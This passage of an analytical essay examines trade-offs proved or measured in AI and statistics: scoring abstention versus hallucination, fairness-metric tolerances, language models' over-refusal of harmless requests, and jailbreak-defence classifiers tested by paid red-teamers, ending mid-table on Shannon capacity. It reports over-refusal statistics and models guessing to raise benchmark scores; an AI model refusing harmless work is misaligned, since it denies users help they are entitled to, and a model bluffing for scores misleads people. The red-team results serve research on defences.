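An invented example shows how declining to answer affects a model's score. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions about birthdays. Its confidence in its answer is 99% for 500 of them, 60% for 135, and 1 in 365 for the other 365, where it can only guess a date. These confidence levels are accurate. The last three columns give the model's total score when a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 0, 1 or 9 points.

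| The model answers | Right | Wrong | Declined | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| every question | 577 | 423 | 0 | 577 | 154 | −3,230 |
| if at least 50% sure | 576 | 59 | 365 | 576 | 517 | 45 |
| if at least 90% sure | 495 | 5 | 500 | 495 | 490 | 450 |

Declining the 365 hopeless questions gives up one correct answer and avoids 364 false ones. Declining the next 135 gives up 81 correct answers to avoid 54 false ones, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is worthwhile. So in this example, the option to decline removes most of the original conflict and leaves a smaller one between avoiding falsehoods and answering questions.

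Better information can reduce the remaining trade-off. If the model could search public records and become 99% sure about the 135 uncertain birthdays, it could answer 635 questions with about 6 mistakes. Searching would not help with a birthday that nobody recorded.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests include a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected gain from answering with confidence c is then c − (1 − c)t/(1 − t), which is positive only when c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. If the question includes the threshold, a single model can adjust its behaviour and do as well as possible at every threshold. Otherwise, no single model is best in general unless it is always right.

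Most tests set no penalty for wrong answers, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The model in the example does best on such a test by answering every question, so its score will fall if a developer makes it more honest about its uncertainty. Part of the apparent conflict between honesty and performance therefore comes from how the tests measure performance.

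A model can also decline a question and still hallucinate, whereas the proofs treat "I don't know" as a complete response that contains no errors. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested language models on concepts that do not exist and examined a small sample of 64 responses in which a model had declined to answer. In 23 of them the model went on to make specific claims about related concepts, and 11 of the 64 contained false information.

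### Which premise the argument needs

Giving up calibration does not always allow a model to avoid falsehoods. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) drops the calibration premise but keeps two others from Kalai and Vempala's framework: that true statements are rare, and that, given the training text, every statement absent from it is equally likely to be true. The paper defines innovation as the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training text, and proves that a model with any innovation almost certainly has some probability of producing a falsehood.

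In the proof, there are U unseen statements, of which at most K are true. Since all the unseen statements are equally likely to be true, each has at most a K/U chance of being true. If U is a million times K, that chance is at most one in a million for any given new statement. The model can't improve these odds by spreading its guesses over many statements or by concentrating on one. Das and Srivastava conclude that, in this framework, only a model that never goes beyond its training text can avoid hallucinations entirely.

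The database satisfies that condition, but the calculator doesn't. The calculator can add two numbers that nobody has added before and produce a new statement that is true. The theorem doesn't apply to it because true sums are not arbitrary, and a calculator can distinguish them from false ones. The argument therefore depends on the premise that nothing distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, which is reasonable for facts about what strangers ate for lunch but a poor description of mathematics.

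The framework's definition of truth also matters, because it counts a statement as true only if the source of the training text could have produced it. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a correct statement that could never appear there would count as a hallucination. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on whether statements are actually true might reduce hallucinations without preventing a model from saying anything new.

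Das and Srivastava also tested the relation with simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. Models that produced more new text also produced more text that human and AI judges did not accept as a review. But such text is not necessarily false, and Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relation holds for modern language models.

### Questions to ask about an impossibility proof

These cases suggest several questions to ask before applying a proof to a real system:

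- Does the proof measure what people care about? Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one with twenty. A proof that some errors must occur in this sense says little about how serious they will be.
- Which premises does the argument use? One way to find out is to remove them one at a time and see whether the conclusion still follows. Microscopists, for example, have seen details smaller than the classical resolution limit by giving up one of its premises.
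- Would the available evidence look different if the premise were false? If not, it can't tell us whether the proof applies.
- Does the bound still require anything once we put in the system's own numbers? A theorem can apply to a system and yet allow it an error rate of zero.
- If a premise fails, does another objective suffer instead? People who avoid a conflict by changing the task should measure what the change costs.
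- If the reply is a proof that a better system exists, what would it take to find one? An answer should specify the data and computing power required, since a system that nobody can find is of no use to a developer.

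## How much a proved conflict costs at the tolerances people accept

A system can satisfy every premise of an impossibility proof and still come close to meeting all the requirements. The fairness theorems in the second section rule out exact equality, but few people who run a risk tool need two groups' error rates to match exactly. They accept some departure from the exact requirement, called a tolerance, and need to know how large a departure the theorem makes unavoidable.

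Suppose that 35% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 reoffend, and that the tool has a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 30% in both groups. The identity then gives false positive rates of 16.2% and 12.9%, a gap of 3.3 percentage points. Now raise the cutoff slightly for group 1. Fewer of its members get a high-risk label, the labels become more reliable, and the tool misses more reoffenders. If group 1's PPV and FNR each rise by three points, its false positive rate becomes

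(0.35/0.65) × (0.27/0.73) × 0.67 = 13.3%

All three gaps are now within three points. The developer could even meet a tolerance of 1.7 points by raising the PPV and FNR by 1.7 points each. Whether a higher cutoff would raise both rates by the same amount depends on the data.

### The fairness region

Bell and colleagues asked how many combinations of rates become possible when each equality only has to hold within a tolerance, γ. They write group 2's false positive rate as group 1's plus a difference between −γ and γ, and do the same for the other rates. The fairness region is the set of combinations that are then mathematically possible.

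They found a formula for its size when the third quantity is accuracy instead of PPV. A group's accuracy is p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)(1 − FPR), so if two groups have the same error rates, their accuracy differs only because p differs. If Δ is the difference in prevalence, all three gaps can stay within γ as long as the FNR and FPR are within 2γ/Δ of each other. On a square chart with one error rate on each axis, these combinations form a diagonal band with an area of

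4γ/Δ − 4γ²/Δ²

With a tolerance of 5 points, the band covers the whole square when prevalences differ by 10 points, 75% of it when they differ by 20, and 44% when they differ by 40.

This formula describes a milder conflict than Chouldechova's. If both error rates are 30% in both groups, accuracy is 70% in each group at any prevalence, so equal accuracy requires neither a tolerance nor perfect prediction. The area also includes tools nobody would want, such as those that are wrong most of the time, and good combinations of error rates that may not be achievable with the available data.

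For PPV, Bell and colleagues found no such formula, so they counted combinations in which every rate is a whole percentage. Across all pairs of prevalences, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, there were still many combinations when prevalences differed by up to 20 points, and more at higher PPVs. The counts depend on using whole percentages, so they are useful only for comparison.

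### Fair lists in five datasets

Bell and colleagues then looked for fair selections in real data from Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese students' grades, Taiwanese loans, a Bangladeshi diabetes questionnaire and an American census survey. They combined 16 outcomes with attributes such as sex, race and education to make 32 cases. In each case, a program searched for a list of k people, where k is the limited number of places available, such as loans or job interviews. The list had to keep each group's PPV, FPR and FNR between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group without reducing the list's overall PPV, which the researchers capped at 70%.

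The program found such a list in 29 of the 32 cases. In 15 of those, lists of any length worked. In the other 14, lists worked only up to a certain length, such as half the people for income and race.

A difference in prevalence is easier to accommodate when both prevalences are near 50%. No list worked for the German exam, where the prevalences were 27.0% for rural students and 8.6% for urban ones. Lists of up to 55% worked for travel time and race, although prevalence ranged from 48.5% to 69.2%, a slightly larger difference. This is because the identity depends on the odds, p/(1 − p), which differ by a factor of 3.9 for the exam and 2.4 for travel time.

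In the diabetes data, where the prevalence was 90% for women and 45% for men, only lists of 5% to 10% of the people worked. The reason seems to be that a short list misses nearly everyone with the outcome, so both false negative rates are close to 100% and their ratio is close to 1. Bell and colleagues suggest instead that shorter lists are easier because a well-calibrated tool can restrict them to the people it scores as most likely to have the outcome, which raises the PPV. That can't explain this result, because a list of any length up to 88% could have had a PPV of 70%. Ignoring rounding, the published prevalences imply that a list of 10% that met the other limits would find only about 5% of the women with the outcome and 19% of the men. The false negative rates of 95% and 81% pass the test, but comparing recall, as Rodolfa and colleagues did, would show a nearly fourfold disparity.

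When Bell and colleagues divided people by race and sex together instead of by race alone, the range of workable lengths shrank for one of the five census outcomes, grew for two and stayed the same for two. They had expected fewer solutions, because the finer division can only widen the largest difference in prevalence.

The program also had access to everyone's actual outcome when it made the lists. The experiment therefore shows that fair lists exist, but not that a model could find them by predicting outcomes. Bell and colleagues leave that question open.

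### What an adjustment costs in accuracy

Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, tried to build such a model by adjusting an existing model's scores. Their method sorts scores into bins and chooses, for each group, the probability of moving a person from one bin to another. It moves scores as little as possible while keeping the gaps between groups within set tolerances on three measures: demographic parity (how often each group gets a score), equalised odds (how often people with the same outcome get that score) and predictive parity (what share of people with that score have the outcome).

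When predictive parity is required, an ordinary solver may stop at an answer that is better than similar ones but far from the best. Hsu and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the solver also calculates a limit on how good any answer could be. This limit guarantees that the solver's answer is within a certain distance of the best one, on average between 1.7% and 17.1% across eight datasets. The guarantee covers only how far scores move in the training data, so accuracy and fairness for new people still have to be measured.

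They measured both in two comparisons with earlier methods. Accuracy here is the AUC, the probability that a random person with the outcome scores higher than a random person without it. Each gap is the largest across all bins.

| Measure on new data | First comparison, before | After | Second comparison, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.7471 | 0.7470 | 0.8319 | 0.8310 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
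| Equalised odds gap | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.014 |
| Predictive parity gap | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.147 | 0.155 |

The method reduced accuracy very little and clearly narrowed two of the gaps. But the gap in predictive parity remained at about 10 points in one comparison and 15 in the other, although the method was meant to at least halve it in the training data. So these results don't show how much accuracy would be lost by making all three gaps small for people outside the training data. Hsu and colleagues suggest that calibrating the original model first might help. They conclude that trade-offs between fairness definitions can be negligible in practice, while accepting that the theoretical limits "remain undisputed".

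### How far relaxation can go

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that relaxing the requirements has its own limit. Suppose a score satisfies calibration and both balance requirements to within a proportion ε. With ε = 0.03, for example, the average score of reoffenders in one group must be within 3% of the average in the other. Then either the prevalences differ by at most f(ε), or prediction is nearly perfect, meaning that reoffenders have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

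f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + ¾)

As ε shrinks to zero, so does f(ε), which recovers the exact theorem, but f(ε) shrinks slowly. At a tolerance of 3% it is 0.22, so the theorem doesn't rule out prevalences that differ by up to 22 percentage points. Reducing f(ε) to 0.05 requires a tolerance of 0.25%. Even when prevalences differ by less than f(ε), a fair score may not exist.

The equation for calibrated scores in the second section gives a tighter limit. Let x and y again be the average scores of non-reoffenders and reoffenders. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

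(p₁ − p₂)(x₂ + 1 − y₂) = (1 − p₁)(x₁ − x₂) + p₁(y₁ − y₂)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the two balance gaps, so at least one gap must be as large as the left-hand side. The left-hand side is the difference in prevalence multiplied by group 2's total average error, which is how far its non-reoffenders score above 0 on average plus how far its reoffenders score below 1 on average. If each balance gap can be at most ε and each group's average score can also be off by up to ε, the left-hand side can be at most 3ε.

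For example, if we turn group 2's labels from the start of this section into calibrated scores, the total average error is 0.67. With a tolerance of 3 points on everything, the prevalences can differ by at most 0.09/0.67, or about 13 points. *The Pokémon Theorem* reaches a similar conclusion about the data given to a model. The more the base rates differ, the more fairness one must give up to keep the same predictive information.

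The labels show the same limit. In the next table, group 2 still has a prevalence of 30%, a PPV of 70%, an FNR of 30% and an FPR of 12.9%.

| Group 1 prevalence | Group 1 FPR with equal PPV and FNR | FPR if PPV and FNR rise 3 points | Remaining FPR gap | Smallest tolerance that works for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 16.2% | 13.3% | 0.5 points | 1.7 points |
| 40% | 20.0% | 16.5% | 3.7 points | 3.3 points |
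| 50% | 30.0% | 24.8% | 11.9 points | 6.6 points |
| 60% | 45.0% | 37.2% | 24.3 points | 9.9 points |

A tolerance of three points stops being enough when group 1's prevalence reaches about 39%. In every row, the smallest workable tolerance is about a third of the difference in prevalence.

### Who chooses the tolerance

Bell and colleagues largely agree with the objection that relaxing a requirement is a moral choice, which can't be settled by arithmetic. They recommend that developers set the tolerance in advance with the people affected and experts in the field. Dai and Xiao call tolerance ranges "normative guardrails" and say the ranges should depend on the risks, the law and the priorities of those involved. Governments already set some tolerances. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) describes the American "80% rule", under which an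 employer's selection rate for a minority group should be at least 80% of the rate for the majority.

A small gap can also affect many people. Suppose a tool assesses a million people in group 1 who will not reoffend. If its false positive rate is three percentage points higher for group 1 than for group 2, it will label 30,000 more of them high-risk than it would at group 2's rate. Even the half-point gap in the first row of the table means about 4,900 more.

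It also matters whether the tolerance is a difference or a ratio. False positive rates of 0.2% and 4% are within five points of each other, but one is 20 times the other. Bell and colleagues used ratios in their experiments for this reason, although the diabetes case shows that ratios can also hide large differences.

Requiring exact equality is no more neutral. In the example with prevalences of 35% and 30%, keeping the PPV and FNR exactly equal leaves a gap of 3.3 points in the FPR, while spreading the difference across all three measures leaves a gap of 1.7 points in each. Somebody has to decide whether three smaller gaps are better than one larger one, and a point of PPV may not matter as much as a point of FPR. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a physician who applies one threshold to every patient's score and can use the score only if it is calibrated. She might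 accept a larger gap in error rates to keep the score's meaning the same for everyone.

Once people have chosen a tolerance, an audit should test against it. Many statistical tests check only whether a gap is exactly zero. With 100,000 non-reoffenders in each group, such a test would probably detect a half-point gap that nobody minds, but with 500 in each, it would often miss a 3.3-point gap. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes testing instead whether the gap exceeds an allowed threshold in a direction chosen in advance, which distinguishes unacceptable gaps from those that are merely detectable.

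### Whether a conflict exists and how large it is

The fairness theorems prove that the exact requirements conflict for every imperfect tool whenever prevalence differs between groups, however small the difference. One can measure the size of the conflict as the smallest tolerance at which all the requirements can be met together. Differences in prevalence of one point and 30 points both create a conflict, but the 30-point difference requires a far larger tolerance.

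As the second section explained, better prediction shrinks this conflict. With prevalences of 50% and 30%, the smallest workable tolerance is 6.6 points for the tool in the table, but it would be about 2.6 points for a tool with a PPV of 90% and an FNR of 10% in group 2. Part of the 6.6 points was therefore contingent on the tool's accuracy, although the conflict is fundamental as long as prediction is imperfect.

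Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that, outside the special cases, people can criticise any set of risk scores as biased in some way. Bell and colleagues conclude that the theorem is not a rigid barrier to fair machine learning. These conclusions are compatible because the inequality that must remain doesn't have to be large enough to matter.

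## What repeated Pareto improvements show

The fairness theorems let people calculate how much conflict must remain. Without such a theorem, the best evidence is often a history of improvements. One team reports a method that does better on both objectives, another team improves on that, and people begin to doubt that the conflict was ever real. Work on language models that refuse too many requests provides a fairly complete history of this kind.

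Language models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse some harmless ones that only sound harmful, which researchers call over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon. A model could avoid ever helping with a harmful request by refusing everything, or avoid over-refusal by answering everything. Any model in between makes both kinds of mistake unless it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly.

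In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that the two objectives conflicted. Later that year, Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI replaced the human judgements of harmlessness with those of a model that followed written principles, and claimed a Pareto improvement. But Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe this early work as mixing or reweighting the two signals, and say that too much weight on harmlessness still leads to over-refusal.

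Three checks help in judging a claimed improvement:

- Did the old and new methods face the same tests, with the same definitions of success?
- Did the researchers tune the old method as carefully as the new one?
- Did the new method make something worse that the comparison leaves out, such as computing cost or delay?

### Training models to give safe answers

OpenAI, where Yuan and colleagues work, trained its earlier models either to comply fully with a request or to refuse it. This made the models sensitive to wording. For example, o3 gave full technical details when asked one question about igniting fireworks, but refused when a slightly more suspicious question asked for the same information.

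Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead of the request. The model may answer fully, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest something else. During training, each answer receives a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h × s

Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a refusal that offers useful alternatives scores 0.5 and 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.5. If the reward were the average of the two scores, the dangerous answer would get 0.5 and the bare refusal 0.55, so training would favor the bare refusal only slightly.

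To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained one model with it and another with refusal training, keeping everything else the same. Human reviewers compared the two models' answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time, with ties in the remaining cases. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had the new training, also did better than o3 on both measures, but GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so the controlled pair is much better evidence.

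Both models took the same tests, but the tests did not directly count wrongful refusals. In a separate, automatically graded evaluation, helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal gets the lowest score on that scale, while a refusal with good alternatives can get a 3. So most of this gain came from more useful refusals rather than fewer refusals. On harmless requests, the gain was small but statistically significant.

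OpenAI had also changed its definition of harm. Its old policy on illicit behaviour required models to refuse anything that resembled advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new one forbids only answers that would materially help someone cause harm, so a general overview of how car thieves work is now acceptable. A looser definition can make a model look both safer and more helpful even if the training method is no better. The automatic grades depend on the policy, but the human reviewers never saw it, so their ratings are more convincing evidence that the method helped.

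The second check is harder to settle because each model represents only one point that its method can reach. The two models had the same amount of safety training, but a refusal-trained model with different settings might have come closer to the new one.

However, the new model in the controlled pair got slightly lower automatic safety grades on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though its failures tended to be less serious. GPT-5 also declined to give the technical details about fireworks that o3 had provided, which is a loss for a licensed technician who needed them. The main comparisons do not include the time or computing power each answer took.

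### Filters around the model

In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) left the language model unchanged and added two classifiers, one to check the user's request and one to check the answer. They trained the classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

The first version of the system was meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers paid people to attack it, and in more than 3,000 hours nobody found a single method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the system also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

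The researchers then expanded the list of harmless topics, adjusted the thresholds and switched to smaller classifiers. With the same weapons covered, the new version refused about 1.74% of traffic, and fewer of the recorded attacks succeeded. Both scores improved, but the comparison favours the new version in two ways. The researchers had deliberately set the first version's thresholds to put protection ahead of everything else, so it was a weak baseline for refusals. The attacks also came from people trying to break the first version, and nobody had yet looked for weaknesses in its replacement.

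A third version covered only chemical weapons. It blocked more than 95% of automated attacks, while the model without classifiers blocked 14%. It also used 23.7% more computing power and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. That increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic reported that it was not statistically significant. Adding these classifiers is not a Pareto improvement over having none, because the much greater protection requires more computing power and perhaps causes some extra refusals. The 0.38 points are also not comparable with the earlier 1.74%, because blocking one kind of weapon is easier than blocking four.

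Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested four designs:

- the previous design, in which one classifier reads the request and another reads the answer on its own;
- an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request;
- a two-stage system, in which a small classifier screens everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one;
- a final system, in which the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the language model has already produced while writing its answer. The probe costs almost nothing and passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

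In the table, a serious vulnerability is one that got answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Added compute (previous design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
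| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The final system is better than the previous design on all three objectives, so it is a Pareto improvement if the measurements are right. But two of the three steps that led to it were trade-offs. The exchange classifier improved protection and refusals but needed 50% more compute. The two-stage system eliminated that extra compute and dominates the exchange classifier, though it is only slightly better on protection. The final system cut compute by another factor of eight but refused 14 more requests in every 100,000. The attained frontier for these four designs consists of the two-stage system and the final one, and a developer still has to choose between them.

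### Checking the classifier results

Anthropic's public summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the final system's refusal rate as an 87% drop. That figure compares the system's 0.05% rate with the 0.38 points from 2025, which was an increase over an unprotected model, came from a small sample of conversations, and concerned only chemical weapons. Cunningham and colleagues also built their own version of the previous design, which refused 0.073% of real traffic. The final system's rate is about 32% lower than that. Most of the 87% drop therefore comes from the difference between the two measurements of the previous design.

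The protection figures are also hard to compare. Each system guarded a different language model from the previous one, except that the exchange classifier and the two-stage system both guarded Claude Opus 4. Before testing the last two systems, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward, and gave the attackers sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, so the figures would understate the improvement. But the researchers also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, so some attackers may not have reported them.

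The vulnerability counts are also very small. If the final system were as vulnerable as the two-stage system, and each attempt were independent, 198,000 attempts would reveal at most one serious vulnerability about half the time. Even at the previous design's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous design. This is somewhat stronger evidence that reading the request and answer together helps. The counts also depend on who is attacking. Experts outside the reward programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found attacks on the two-stage system that worked across all the questions.

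The researchers set both the previous design and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations, which makes the comparison fairer than one between a strict system and a lenient one. But the exchange classifier used a larger model to read the answers, and Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers are more robust. The previous design might also have improved with a larger model. Similarly, the two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but screening in two stages accounts for only a factor of 1.8. The other factor of 3 came from an updated classifier and a more efficient way of running it.

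The table includes compute, so it would show any increase there, but it omits delay, which could have increased. The probe may also be worse for scientists, because it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. This is easy to miss in an average over all traffic. If scientists send one request in 200 and the share of their requests refused rises from 1% to 3%, the overall refusal rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points.

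### Why harmless requests trigger refusals

Improvements like these are less surprising if over-refusal comes from accidents of training. Kim and Kim tested one such accident. Training examples of refusals usually begin with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", followed by an explanation. Kim and Kim suspected that models learn to connect the phrase with superficial features of the request, such as the words "blow up".

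They trained the same models on different versions of 256 safety examples, mixed with 1,024 ordinary ones. With the phrase and the explanation, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the harmless but alarming-sounding questions in one test. With only the explanation, it answered 71%, while its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one set and rose from 2% to 6% on another. When the explanations also named what was wrong with the particular request, it answered 80% of the harmless questions and complied with 4% and 5% of the harmful requests in the two sets. Both changes made the model much more helpful but slightly less safe, so neither was a strict Pareto improvement.

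In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied the harmless parts of harmful training examples. A request for help in making a fake testimonial video contains the harmless phrase "create a video", and a model that learns to refuse it may start to refuse other requests about videos. The researchers removed the harmful part of each example and trained models to answer what was left. In one model, 248 of these examples worked much better than about 22,000 ordinary ones. The average refusal rate across five sets of harmless requests fell from 90% to 29%, while the average success rate of attacks rose from 0.5% to 4.4%.

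The paper also combines the two averages into a single score, which improved from 90 to 33 (lower is better). A combined score can improve even when one of its parts gets worse, so it can't show a Pareto improvement. The baseline was also weak. The model trained with ordinary examples refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems, and someone could probably have tuned it better.

Xue and colleagues measured refusal by searching answers for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Kim and Kim had another language model judge the answers and compared its judgments with human ones. Searching for phrases would have made Kim and Kim's method look better than it was, because a model that never learned the stock phrases can refuse without using them.

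Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, describe a "fundamental dilemma" in which better defence against attacks "inevitably" means more over-refusal. They found that models represent wrongly refused requests in much the same way as malicious ones. One earlier defence let only 5.46% of attacks succeed but refused 75.96% of the harmless requests in a test of over-refusal. However, they also propose a training method that reduces the overlap between the two kinds of representation. The dilemma is therefore fundamental, at most, for training methods that don't reduce this overlap.

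The method in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) is a good case for the third check. It rewards a model for exploring harmful interpretations in its reasoning and then for giving a safe final answer. Kim and Kumar claim the best balance between safety and refusals among open models of the same class and size. But the safety score covers only the final answer, so a company that shows the reasoning to users, or fails to keep it private, would also have to count the harmful text in it against the method.

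### Catch-up and frontier shift

A developer that improves on its own earlier model may only be catching up with its competitors. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured both kinds of mistake in 21 models with public weights. The table shows the results for six of them on the OR-Bench test.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
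|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.79% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2.91% | 0.33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate fell by two thirds, and the small rise in harmful answers is within the margin of error. On this test, Meta was catching up with the existing frontier. Alibaba had released Qwen-2-7B a few weeks earlier, and it refused fewer harmless requests than Llama-3.1-8B, with about the same rate of harmful answers.

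On the full results, only Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B are on the attained frontier. Qwen-2.5-32B makes so few mistakes of either kind that the test can barely detect a conflict, though harder requests might bring it back. The measurements of harmful answers are also uncertain. On another test, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 0.11% of harmful requests according to one judging model and 1.12% according to a second. The audit includes no proprietary models and none released after about early 2025, so it can't show where the frontier is now.

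To separate catch-up from frontier shift, Fare and colleagues used a measure called the Malmquist index. Suppose a system's output rises from 60 to 90 while the best attainable output, given the same inputs, rises from 100 to 120. The system was at 60% of the frontier and is now at 75%, so

catch-up = (90/120) ÷ (60/100) = 0.75 ÷ 0.60 = 1.25

frontier shift = 120 ÷ 100 = 1.2

total growth = 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5

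which matches the rise from 60 to 90. If the system had stayed at 60, its catch-up would have been 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 0.83, because the frontier would have moved away from it.

When a system has two outputs, economists measure how far it could scale up both in the same proportion before reaching the frontier. The frontier may have moved further for some combinations of outputs than for others. If it moved by a factor of 1.2 for the system's old combination and 1.3 for its new one, the index uses the geometric mean, √(1.2 × 1.3), or about 1.25.

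This calculation needs results for many systems on the same test at both dates. The four classifier designs all came from one company, so their results can't show how much of the gain was new to the world. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI was already using a low-compute filter to decide which traffic needed a check that used more compute, although its filter looked for sensitive topics instead of attacks. Part of Anthropic's reduction in compute may therefore have been catch-up. Even with a common test, economists can only compare a system with the best results they have seen, so some catch-up will look like frontier shift if the leading company keeps its results private.

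### What a series can refute

A frontier shift shows that the earlier frontier was not the limit. If the measurements are right, the final classifier system shows that the previous design's protection was possible with less compute and fewer refusals. After several shifts, it is reasonable to expect the present frontier to move too, especially when researchers have found a cause that developers have not yet fixed, such as stock phrases in the training data.

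But successes, however many, don't show that there is no limit. Suppose three successive methods provide the same protection but refuse 4%, 2% and 1% of harmless requests. The next method might refuse 0.5%, or the lowest possible rate might be 0.9%. The three results are compatible with both possibilities, so extrapolating from them requires further assumptions.

Over-refusal probably does have a limit, because people with different intentions can send the same message. Suppose that one message, word for word, makes up 0.02% of harmless requests and 5% of harmful ones, and that the system sees only the message. If it answers a fraction q of the time, then this message alone gives

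wrongful refusals = 0.02% × (1 − q)

harmful answers = 5% × q

The system can avoid all wrongful refusals by answering 5% of the harmful requests, or avoid all harmful answers by refusing 0.02% of the harmless ones. Better training cannot bring both kinds of error to zero. Yet a system that now refuses 0.05% of harmless requests could improve for some time before this limit mattered.

Safe completions can reduce the conflict, since a general answer may satisfy many students and help few criminals. The conflict remains when a student needs exactly the detail that a criminal would use. A company that verified its users' identities would have information beyond the message, and could give that detail to people with a legitimate reason to ask for it.

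## Estimating where improvement will stop

People estimate where improvement will stop either by proving a limit from the definition of the task or by fitting a curve to past results and finding the level at which it flattens. The best-known proved limit comes from information theory, and research on robust image classifiers provides a carefully fitted one.

### Repeating every bit

Suppose that a noisy radio link carries bits and flips 11% of them at random. The sender wants few errors and also a high rate, which is the number of message bits per bit transmitted. An obvious way to reduce errors is to send every bit three times and let the receiver take a majority vote. The vote is wrong if at least two of the three copies flip, which has a probability of

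3 × 0.11² × 0.89 + 0.11³ = 0.034

With three copies, the error rate falls from 11% to 3.4%, but the transmission rate drops to 1/3. With 11 copies, the error rate is 0.05% and the transmission rate is 1/11. Getting below one error in a million takes 25 copies. The sender can make errors as rare as she likes, but only by driving the transmission rate towards zero, so greater reliability always seems to require a lower rate.

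### The limit Shannon proved

Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, proved in 1948 that this conflict ends at a positive rate. Each channel has a capacity. At any rate below it, some code makes errors as rare as desired, and at rates above it no code does. For a channel that flips a share p of the bits, the capacity is

C(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0.50 when p is 0.11.

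The proof relies on coding long blocks instead of single bits. In a block of 10,000 bits, the channel flips about 1,100 and hardly ever more than 1,225. There are fewer than 2^5,400 ways to flip 1,225 bits or fewer. Suppose the sender and receiver agree on a random list of 2^4,500 blocks, one for each 4,500-bit message. The receiver looks for a block on the list that differs from what arrived in at most 1,225 places. The chance that a given wrong block is this close is less than 2^5,400/2^10,000, or 2^−4,600. With 2^4,500 blocks on the list, the chance that at least one wrong block is this close is below 2^−100. The receiver therefore recovers the whole message more than 9,999 times in 10,000, at a rate of 0.45. Sending every bit three times is slower and gets 3.4% of the bits wrong.

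The same counting explains the upper limit. Flipping about 1,100 of a block's bits can produce any of roughly 2^5,000 likely versions. Only 2^10,000 blocks exist, so at most about 2^5,000 messages can have versions that don't overlap. This limits the rate to about half a message bit for each bit sent.

At rates above a channel's capacity, some errors are unavoidable. The lowest possible share of wrong bits is the value of e at which the rate times C(e) equals the capacity.

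| Rate | Error rate with repetition | Lowest possible error rate |
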